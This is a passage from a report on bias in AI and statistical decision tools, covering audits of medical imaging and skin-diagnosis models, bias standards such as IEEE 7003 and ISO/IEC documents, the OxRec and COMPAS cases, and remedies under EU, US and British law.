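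The effect of unfamiliar diseases is large enough to take seriously. The evidence on skin tone is weaker, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images and the researchers measured the gap between the best and worst groups. Chance alone produces a gap above zero, even when a model works equally well for everyone. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled many studies, reports an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin. Clinics probably need photographs of both more diseases and more skin tones, since adding images of cancers on dark skin will not teach a program to recognise eczema.

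### Newer models compared with doctors

Vision-language models learn from images together with text, such as the original radiology reports, and can answer questions about conditions that nobody has labelled. In principle, they could therefore avoid some labelling errors. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared one of these models, CheXzero, with three radiologists. On the three conditions with detailed results, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but the rate at which it missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

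This comparison used only 666 Stanford images. If they have the same racial mix as the full collection, about 36 show Black patients, too few for a precise estimate. A larger test used 39,053 Spanish images and covered 48 findings. The model's miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of the findings. Its miss rates for young adults and people over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points on 45 of them. Some of the age gap probably reflects real differences in how common the findings are.

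Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* found no significant differences by sex or age, but did not test race. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* introduces a model called BiasCareVL and reports that the model's accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between Asian, Black and white patients, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 points for human experts. It measured overall accuracy for each of 26 diseases, which can hide differences between groups in how often a rare disease is missed.

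Results for skin images are also unsettled. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarises a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images, in which the model detected melanoma less reliably on darker skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) claims that SkinGPT-R1 reduces bias across all skin types, but on one standard test the model scored only 41% for the worst-served group.

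Gaps have narrowed in particular models, but these studies do not show a general improvement. They use different measures, and many rely on the same few public collections. Only two of the large X-ray collections record race.

### When AI advises the doctor

Doctors usually make the final diagnosis, so a doctor's accuracy with the program's help is what matters to patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs of 46 skin diseases, suggested up to three diagnoses for each, and then saw the program's suggestion.

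Without help, dermatologists included the correct disease among their suggestions 38% of the time, and primary-care doctors did so 19% of the time. Doctors of all kinds were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The program was right 47% of the time and was about equally accurate for all skin tones. For the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the share of correct first choices from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors.

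The program's help widened primary-care doctors' gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The program itself was equally accurate for both, so an audit of it alone would have missed this effect. The researchers suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so have more trouble judging the program's suggestions. They found no significant widening among dermatologists.

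The share of correct first choices was also lower when the button for making the program's suggestion the first choice was moved to the bottom of the list, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care doctors.

Groh's study was an online experiment in which doctors saw one photograph and no patient, and there is little to compare it with. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students, 11 of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. Of the 16, only Groh's tested the effect of AI help.

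### Laboratory errors and harm to patients

The audits of X-ray and skin programs described here counted wrong answers on stored images and did not follow any patients whose treatment depended on those answers. They show that a program could harm some groups more than others, but not how often this has happened. In the kidney case, by contrast, hospitals could identify individual patients and calculate how much waiting time each had lost.

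Studies of real clinics are much rarer. Three of the 16 studies that Ding and colleagues reviewed measured misdiagnosis in actual patients, and these examined doctors' diagnoses rather than AI's. Two found more misdiagnosis among people with darker skin, and one found no difference.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI product in use that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system. Patient mortality did not change. This is reassuring overall, but an average for all patients could hide harm to a small group.

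In the same study, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the program reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have become less critical. To find out whether this change harms any group, a hospital would have to record the program's answer, the radiologist's decision and the patient's later diagnosis, and compare them by group.

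## What standards on bias say, and which lessons came from these cases

Since 2017, engineers, officials and researchers have written technical standards on AI bias, which commonly recommend comparing a system's results by group after release. In a standard, a professional or official body sets out an agreed way of doing something. Organisations can ignore it unless a law, contract or customer requires them to follow it. Of the main cases, COMPAS has the clearest evidence of having influenced these standards. Most of the other lessons resemble a case but have no documented link to it.

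### How IEEE 7003 came about

The engineering association IEEE publishes the *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (IEEE 7003-2024). *Algorithmic bias* (Koene, 2017) explains why Koene and the Oxford researcher Paula Boddington proposed it. The article's first example is COMPAS, citing ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. The others are passport-photo software that misread Asian people's eyes as closed, a beauty-contest algorithm that favoured white features, and a Google system that seemed to show ads for better-paid jobs more often to men.

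Koene chaired the working group, so this is direct evidence that COMPAS helped prompt the project. Horizon CDT's *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations* (2017) shows that the group already existed in April 2017, before the care-management study and England's exam grades, so neither can have prompted the project.

The drafters expected to finish the standard within about three years but took more than seven. According to IEEE (2025), its board approved the standard in December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025. The drafters therefore had time to learn from the later cases. But the IEEE Standards Association's *The Bias Against Bias*, in which the group's chairs and members explained their draft, takes its examples from shop credit, hiring and face recognition, not from exam grades or hospital scores.

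### What IEEE 7003 asks for

An organisation that follows the standard keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias from the first design until it retires the system. DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the main steps:

- Early in the design, the organisation identifies its stakeholders, meaning both the people who influence the system and the people it affects.
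- It assesses how bias could harm each group, and updates this assessment as the system changes.
- It checks whether the data represent all the groups, especially marginalised ones, and records what it included or left out.
- After release, it watches for drift and retrains the system if necessary.
- It tells users and regulators what the system is for and where its limits are.

Drift is either data drift, a change in the distribution $P(X)$ of the recorded facts about people, or concept drift, a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution of the outcome given those facts. A letting agency has data drift if many more students start to apply, and concept drift if a recession makes tenants with the same income more likely to pay late.

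The working group does not try to remove all bias. Its vice chair, Christopher Clifton, points out that a shop's credit algorithm should be biased against people who cannot repay, and that a system with no bias would decide at random. Koene considers bias unwanted when a difference in results cannot be traced to differences in the input that are relevant to the task. This test does not clearly settle how to treat criminal records, which are relevant to predicting arrests but also reflect unequal policing.

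*IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018), a progress report, distinguished "unjustified" bias, for which nobody has given an operational reason, from "inappropriate" bias, which is legally or morally unacceptable where the system is used. The distinction is useful because it means an operational reason alone does not make a bias acceptable.

### The other documents

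The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two documents on bias in AI. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers the sources of bias and how to measure and treat it. *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) focuses on treatment. In the United States, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues wrote guidance for the federal standards agency, NIST, titled *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They consider a purely statistical definition of bias too narrow because much of the problem comes from people and institutions.

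The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on bias, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). For health data, the international research project STANDING Together published 29 recommendations in December 2024.

| Document | What it is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary standard, free to download | Active |
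| NIST SP 1270 | Guidance from a US agency | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Technical report, which informs but sets no requirements | Current; Europe adopted it in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | Technical specification, a step short of a full standard | Published; Europe adopted it in 2024 |
| prEN 18283 | Draft European standard | Draft listed for November 2026 |
| STANDING Together | Recommendations agreed by researchers and other experts | Published in 2024 |

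Singapore also issued its own edition of the ISO/IEC report in 2026, under its committee for biomedical and health standards, according to Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026).

### Choosing a fairness measure and giving the reason

After the results were known, ProPublica and Northpointe argued over which measure should apply. In an invented example in the ISO/IEC report, a lender chooses its measures before testing. It requires approval rates for immigrants and other applicants to be within two percentage points of each other, both overall and among creditworthy applicants. The system passes because it approves 88 of 100 immigrants and 90 of 100 others, and 98% of creditworthy immigrants and 99% of creditworthy others. Choosing first stops the lender from trying several measures and reporting the one that looks best.

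The example leaves out the hard part of the COMPAS dispute. The measures conflict only when base rates differ, and in the example 90 of the 100 applicants in each group are creditworthy. It also uses too few people to test such a narrow limit. With 100 applicants in each group, approval rates would often differ by four points by chance. The lender would need about 1,900 in each group to measure the gap to within two points.

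In the report's other example the base rates do differ, and the lender requires only equal approval rates:

| | Immigrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Approved applicants | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects | 15 of 80 (19%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Approved applicants who are creditworthy | 65 of 70 (93%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |

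This system is unbiased by the lender's own rule, although it rejects creditworthy immigrants more than twice as often as other creditworthy applicants. The drafters warn that it could lead to accusations of discrimination, since it fails every other fairness test they define. But it satisfies predictive parity, as the last row shows, so the lender could defend it just as Northpointe defended COMPAS. The lender should therefore have to explain why its chosen measure suits the decision, as well as name that measure in advance.

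This lesson has the best-documented link to a case. The report's bibliography lists both ProPublica's *Machine Bias* and the paper in which Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the measures conflict, so the drafters clearly knew about the dispute. The bibliography cannot show which advice came from that dispute.

### Examining the label

The IEEE working group counts the developers' choice of target as a main source of bias. Its example is a system that manages workers to maximise their output and ignores their health. Predicting medical spending to find sick patients, as the care-management score did, resembles this mistake, but the IEEE Standards Association article does not mention that score.

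Whether a bias profile would reveal such a mistake depends on who writes it. Optum could truthfully have recorded that its score was meant to predict cost and did so accurately. The hospital wanted to find patients who needed help, so it would have had to explain why it was using a prediction of cost. A hospital that buys a score therefore needs its own profile rather than relying only on the vendor's.

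The ISO/IEC report recommends checking samples of labels and, where the labels depend on expert judgement, having several experts review them without seeing each other's answers. This would help with X-ray labels or essay marks, but not with the care-management score, because the insurance bills used as its labels were accurate. The report does list the definition of labels as a possible source of bias. Its bibliography includes neither the care-management study nor anything on England's exam grades, although the report came out after both.

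The European draft could be weaker on this point. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If a developer specifies a cost score and delivers it, the developer might argue that it contains no unwanted bias. The reference to deployers helps, because a hospital could specify that it wants to find the sickest patients.

### Testing on the people the system will score

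Standards bodies want developers to test a system on data from an independent source and to report accuracy separately for each group. According to the ISO/IEC report, evaluators can also look for proxies by adding demographic data back for the test, even if the system itself does not use that data. Such a test could have exposed the bias in the Dutch student-finance agency's fraud checks much sooner.

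The drafters cite a 2016 Bloomberg report on Amazon's same-day delivery as an example of comparing a system's results with census or postcode data. As far as their references show, they did not take this advice from the main cases.

*Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) defines training data as representative if they are large and varied enough for the system to reach acceptable accuracy in the population it will serve. A sample that matches the population's proportions may not meet this definition. If 3% of a clinic's patients have very dark skin, a proportional sample of 1,000 photographs will include about 30 from these patients, and perhaps only one or two of those will show a given disease.

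STANDING Together addresses the same problem in health data. It recommends that people who compile a data set describe who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded traits such as ethnicity. It also recommends that people who build or test AI with the data report how well the AI works for different groups. This advice closely fits the problems with X-ray and skin images, but that does not show that those studies inspired it. Better documentation also has limits, because stating that an X-ray collection lacks data on race does not let anyone measure racial differences in it.

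### Setting limits of use

Under IEEE 7003, developers state the "application boundaries" for which they designed and tested a system. They also help users avoid errors in interpreting its output, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause. By 2018, Koene and colleagues had planned to include both practices in the standard.

In 2017 Koene described COMPAS as software that advises on sentencing, a use its developers had not intended. But Koene criticized it for apparent racial bias, not for misuse. It is documented that COMPAS influenced the project, but not that it influenced this particular advice.

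An example in the ISO/IEC report shows how a system can fail outside the area it was designed for. Experts write fixed rules for spotting smugglers, based on their experience of one kind of smuggling. Officials who use these rules in a different area may wrongly single out particular groups of people.

People can ignore a tool's stated limits. The prosecutor in Eric Loomis's case used the COMPAS scores despite the warning that came with them.

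### Checking the software

Standards on bias are less specific about ordinary programming errors. The ISO/IEC report suggests having separate teams train and evaluate a model, and having the evaluators test the complete system as well as the model. Smith shows that the 2024 specification also draws on an existing series of software-testing standards.

These practices are sensible, but an organisation could follow them and still skip the simple test with invented clients that would have exposed the faults in OxRec. Those faults became public in 2026, after these documents were published, so they cannot have influenced the advice. The faulty QRISK2 program was already known in 2016, but the advice only resembles a lesson from that case.

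### Monitoring after release

The IEEE group wants organisations to repeat the bias review at regular intervals and whenever they use a system in a new setting. The ISO/IEC report follows an established practice in banking, where lenders introduce credit-scoring systems together with an approved plan for monitoring them. The care-management and OxRec cases are also good arguments for monitoring, but the report uses the banking example instead.

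Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. For years, the Dutch probation service collected data it could have used to refit OxRec, but it did not do so. According to the IEEE Standards Association, an organisation can use the bias profile to decide whether to repair a system or stop using it.

### What IEEE 7003 would have changed for OxRec

If the Dutch probation service had followed IEEE 7003 when it introduced OxRec in 2018, a good stakeholder list would have included people in detention, people with severe mental illness, and people with a migration background in poor neighbourhoods. Staff would then have had to record that OxRec could not take psychosis into account and would underestimate the risk for people who had it.

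The data review would probably have identified the move from Swedish to Dutch clients and the changed variable definitions. The service would also have had to justify using neighbourhood and income. Doing this seriously would have meant comparing OxRec with a version that left them out.

The software faults would have been harder to find. The wrong weight for drug misuse changed the scores too little to show up reliably in comparisons between groups. Staff could have noticed the swapped formulas by comparing predicted with actual reoffending separately for detained people and everyone else. If they had compared only men with women, or people with and without a migration background, the underestimates for detained people and the overestimates for others could largely have cancelled out.

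The standard would have revealed several of OxRec's problems, but it could not have forced the service to fix them. The service could have recorded in a bias profile the same reasoning it used to dismiss Van Dijck's warning about ethnic profiling.

### Criticisms and the drafters' replies

IEEE 7003 sets no maximum gap between groups, so two companies could both follow it even if one tolerated a difference of 2 percentage points in false positive rates and the other tolerated 20. The drafters respond that the best solution depends on the context and that research keeps improving the methods. Koene and colleagues therefore planned to list classes of methods with references to current work, rather than prescribe one method for every system.

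This is a good reason not to set one number for courts, schools and hospitals, but a weaker reason to have no numbers within a single field. For example, a numerical warning level that the testing company ETS set for its essay software helped identify the problem with essays from China.

A voluntary standard may also attract mainly the organisations that need it least. Working-group member Clare James expects some companies to find the process "challenging to their self-image", because they have to examine how their products affect people. The standard is partly meant to prompt this examination, but it also gives such companies a reason to avoid the standard. DLA Piper suggests that companies may be able to use parts of the standard to meet their legal duties, which would be a stronger incentive to adopt it. The firm sells help with this work, so it has an interest in the standard's success.

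The most serious criticism is that an organisation can follow the process and still produce an unfair system. Koene and colleagues, aware of this, planned introductory chapters on the law, psychology and cultural context of bias so that developers would engage with the ethical problem instead of treating the standard as a "tick-box" exercise. These chapters may help willing developers, but they cannot make anyone engage with the problem.

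Koene later made a stronger claim for the finished standard, saying in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* that it will provide the accountability needed to show that developers create and use algorithms without negative bias against protected groups. A record of the process is not enough to show this. An organisation also has to publish the system's results for each group and let someone else check them.

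The drafting groups also have representation problems. IEEE's group had 78 members in early 2018, divided fairly evenly between universities, industry and civil society. Of the 39 who gave their location, 17 were in the United States or Britain, and only one was in Africa. Koene and colleagues acknowledged this imbalance, and the group later surveyed its members several times to try to correct it.

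European standards attract similar criticism. *Standardised bias?* describes problems of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights in their drafting. These problems matter more than they would in a purely voluntary document because companies can use harmonised European standards to show that they comply with the AI Act, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains.

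In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on AI standards. If the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish the standard without a final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand, and stresses that all stakeholders can still take part in the consultation. If the bias standard takes this route, they could publish it with a weakness in its treatment of labels even after a patients' group had pointed it out.

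## Who must answer for a biased system, and what remedies the law gives

Standards on bias are voluntary, so they don't settle who is responsible when a system treats a group unfairly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly does, by placing duties in advance on the organisations that make and use certain systems. People in Britain and the United States depend mainly on older discrimination and data-protection laws, which mostly work afterwards, when someone complains or sues.

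### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. In criminal justice, the Act, as reprinted by Springlex, lists tools as high-risk if they assess a person's risk of reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling of natural persons". Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Act bans predicting crime from profiling alone.

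In education, the EU AI Act lists as high-risk those systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assign students to a level of education or watch for cheating during tests. Essay-marking software is therefore high-risk if it evaluates what students have learned. AI-text detectors are a less clear case, because the entry on cheating refers to tests and many schools use detectors on homework.

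Medical AI usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act through the rules for regulated products. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a listed law such as the Medical Devices Regulation, and that law must require an outside body to assess it before sale. The Act separately lists as high-risk AI used for emergency triage or by public authorities to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A care-management score like Optum's might therefore be high-risk in a public hospital but not in a private one.

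A developer can argue that a system on the list of sensitive uses does too little to count as high-risk. Developers cannot make this argument for systems that profile people, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### Providers, deployers and start dates

The provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, must manage risks, examine the data for bias, keep technical records, allow human oversight and ensure accuracy. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the results and assign competent people to oversee the system. Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

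This division would fit the care-management case. The company would answer for what its score predicts, and the hospital for using a prediction of cost to find sick patients. The Dutch probation service would probably have both roles for OxRec, because it put a published formula into its own software. It could not pass responsibility for the swapped formulas to the researchers in Oxford.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

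| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for listed uses, including criminal justice and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

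A company that first sells an essay-marking program before December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. The exception is a program intended for public authorities, which must meet the 2030 deadline. If the company significantly changes the design, the duties apply at once. This spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason not to improve an old product.

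The postponement has critics on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they buy time but leave in place what she considers over-regulation. For the people these systems score, the objection is the delay itself. Companies had a fair complaint that they could not easily prepare without standards, but the extra time will help only if the standards arrive. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

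### Is a fixed formula an AI system?

These duties apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The probation service says it is not one, because the formula does not keep learning. The Justice and Security Inspectorate disagrees in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* and expects most of the duties to apply from August 2030.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, "may" adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The word "may" means that a system doesn't have to adapt to meet the definition, so the service's argument fails. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) agree with the Inspectorate in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an analysis in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*, and add that most machine-learning systems now in use also stay fixed after training.

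Whether OxRec "infers" is harder to settle. The Inspectorate argues that it does, because its weights come from a regression on labelled Swedish records, which is supervised machine learning.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this convincing at first sight but consider two objections. One is that the European Commission's guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec probably does not qualify, since no rule of thumb could reproduce a score that combines 13 answers.

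The other objection is that in a classical regression people choose the variables and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn from the data that, say, young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. But the naive Bayes method used in spam filters also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that statistics and machine learning do not differ in principle. Researchers mainly distinguish them by purpose, using statistics to explain relationships and machine learning to predict new cases, and by that test OxRec is machine learning.

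They still think a narrower reading is defensible, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU Court of Justice has the final word. They also question the Inspectorate's view that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI because people devised their rules. That exception seems meant for programs that carry out simple instructions, such as finding every customer who bought a certain product, whereas the points in these three tools come from statistical research. Some risk tools can also be filled in on paper, and the same points table would then fall outside the Act because no machine is involved.

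Bijlsma and colleagues do not settle how broadly to read the Act. A broad reading could turn it into a law on statistics, with unintended effects on schools, lenders and doctors, while a narrow one would leave people unprotected against a score that can affect their liberty. The broad reading seems less risky because the heavy duties apply only to high-risk uses. A shop that forecasts demand with a regression, for example, would take on few obligations. The harm in cases such as OxRec and the kidney formula also had little to do with the complexity of the mathematics.

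The answer matters before 2030. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone already applies, including to old systems. The Inspectorate considers OxRec lawful under the ban only because an officer makes the final assessment and also uses other information. If the service significantly changes OxRec's design after 2 December 2027, it will have to comply with the high-risk duties immediately.

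### Sensitive data for finding bias

An organisation cannot measure ethnic bias without data on people's ethnicity, which EU data-protection law treats as sensitive. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers of AI of any risk level to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These organisations must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, record their reasons for using it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

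This would remove one obstacle to testing OxRec by origin, provided that OxRec is an AI system. If the service successfully argued that OxRec falls outside that definition, it would also be unable to use this permission.

Two of the safeguards could hinder remedies. One bars the organisation from giving other parties access to the data, although outsiders found the bias in COMPAS and in the care-management score. The other, early deletion, could make it harder to identify the people a system had harmed. American hospitals could correct transplant waiting times only because their records still showed which patients were Black. The privacy risk is real, but a rule that let independent auditors work inside the organisation would protect people's data without leaving the organisation to check itself.

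The amendment expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, or for anyone to look for it in systems that are not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty when the postponed rules start.

### Automated decisions and nominal human involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. A separate directive sets similar limits for police and other criminal-justice authorities.

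An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every result the computer produces. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a rejected borrower could have been left without protection, because the agency could deny making the decision and the bank could say its own staff had made it.

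The OxRec case shows how hard it is to judge whether human involvement is real. The software automatically put the percentages and risk category into the officer's report, and some officers told the Inspectorate that OxRec meant they had to think and justify less. In a 2021 university study of officers' judgements, the score was the strongest influence on assessments of violent risk. But officers could depart from the score, some said they still had to justify their assessment in full, and a judge made the final decision. The Inspectorate saw a risk that human involvement was not meaningful, but did not find that it was absent.

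It cited guidance from the Dutch data-protection authority that a reviewer must understand how a tool works well enough to judge when its result is wrong. OxRec's users were not given an explanation that would let them do this. The service had also not done a data-protection impact assessment for OxRec or the other three tools, which the GDPR requires for this kind of profiling whether or not the tool is AI.

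Training could help, but the legal duty to provide it has weakened. The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any employee reaches a particular level.

### The right to an explanation

Under the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights.

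A student marked down by software could use this right, but a patient whose X-ray a program misread generally could not, because the right does not cover AI that is high-risk only as a regulated product. It is also unclear when the right will take effect in practice. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in a chapter that lawmakers did not postpone, but the right depends on a high-risk classification that does not apply until December 2027.

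The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision. AlgoSoc points out in a commentary that the new right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. The GDPR right may be stronger. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data to reach the result, and that sending a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Eric Loomis got a warning that the method was secret.

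### American law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the federal health department required providers to start making reasonable efforts by 1 May 2025 to find patient-care decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule also covers non-automated tools, so it would have applied to the old kidney formula whether or not the formula counted as AI.

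The search for inputs would have worked less well for the care-management score, which used age and sex but not race. A hospital could have listed the score, checked it for age and sex bias, and missed the racial bias. The rule's general ban on discriminating through such tools covers racial bias even when race is not an input, but it includes no guidance on where to look. Hospitals objected that they often cannot inspect a vendor's product. The department answered that what is reasonable depends partly on a provider's size and on what the developer has disclosed. That standard is fair to small clinics, though it could also benefit hospitals that don't ask developers for information.

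Federal policy has moved away from enforcement against unintended discrimination. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the Justice Department later removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules for recipients of federal money. According to the order, the doctrine pushes organisations to take race into account to avoid being sued. This can happen, for example if a court sets a separate score threshold for each race. But changing a care score to predict illness instead of cost reduces the disparity while still applying the same rule to every patient.

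The retreat matters especially for hospitals and schools. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so they depended on agencies to do it. In employment law, workers can sue on their own because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute.

The Constitution provides little remedy either. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a claim under the equal protection clause has required proof of a discriminatory purpose, which ProPublica's error rates could not have provided.

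States have taken different approaches:

- Colorado's AI act of 2024, as passed, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects. It also let people correct their data and appeal to a human where feasible. The legislature postponed the act before it could take effect.
- Texas has banned AI systems built or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully since January 2026. A disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove that intent.
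- California has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician has to decide, and the software may not rely solely on group data.

The Texas approach protects companies from liability for a disparity they did not intend, but it would not have covered the care-management score. Colorado's would have been more likely to cover it, but would have required assessments and records that companies considered too burdensome. In both states only the attorney general can enforce the act, so an injured person cannot sue under it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and criticised Colorado's by name. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. Its supporters want one national rule instead of fifty, while opponents say that blocking state laws without passing a federal one would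 leave people with less protection.

### British law

The public-sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their work affects people with protected traits. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, but they don't have to achieve any particular result.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to face-recognition software used by South Wales Police. The police had broken the duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. The maker's refusal to disclose details on grounds of commercial secrecy did not excuse the police, since a public body cannot pass the duty to its supplier.

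Meeting the duty can still leave questions about bias unresolved. British prisons use software to recommend how secure a prison each inmate needs, and staff confirm or override the result. The prison service's equality assessment found that the tool did not seem to have caused a small rise in the over-representation of ethnic-minority and Muslim men in higher-security categories. The Prison Reform Trust (2025) calls the assessment careful, but notes that it does not explain the existing over-representation. Biased intelligence reports could have caused this before the tool was used. The government says it carried out a thorough bias evaluation of another tool, which estimates a prisoner's risk of violence and feeds into the same decisions, but gives no results.

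The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed British limits on automated decisions. Organisations can now make a wider range of significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that they inform the person, accept objections and offer a human review. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. The new rules rely on people to notice a mistake and complain. A student graded by an algorithm after exams were cancelled, as in England in 2020, might get a human review, but the reviewer would have no exam script to check.

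### What a wronged person can obtain

| | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of false data | General right under the GDPR | Depends on the sector, such as health or school records | General right under data-protection law |
| New decision | Human review of solely automated decisions | Depends on the programme or state | Human review of solely automated decisions; courts can also quash a public body's decision |
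| Compensation | For damage from a data breach of the law, or under national discrimination law | Mainly for intentional discrimination; lost pay in some employment cases | For discrimination, including injured feelings, or for data-protection breaches |
| Withdrawal of the tool | Regulators can order it under the AI Act once the duties apply | By court order or agency settlement | By court order, or indirectly after a court declares the use unlawful |

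The AI Act gives an injured person a right to complain to a regulator but no right to compensation. To get compensation under the GDPR, a person has to show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious. EU product liability rules apply to software sold from 9 December 2026 and make its manufacturer liable for defects. They cover injuries such as a missed cancer, but not discrimination alone.

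Few of these remedies reach people who don't know that a system harmed them. The correction of American transplant waiting times reached such people because hospitals had to search for everyone affected. That requirement came from the transplant network's own policy, not a lawsuit.

In a European or British discrimination case, the claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate or that its rule was justified. An American worker who alleges disparate impact must prove the disparity and identify the practice that caused it. The employer must then show that the practice is necessary for the job, but the worker can still win by proving that a less harmful alternative existed.

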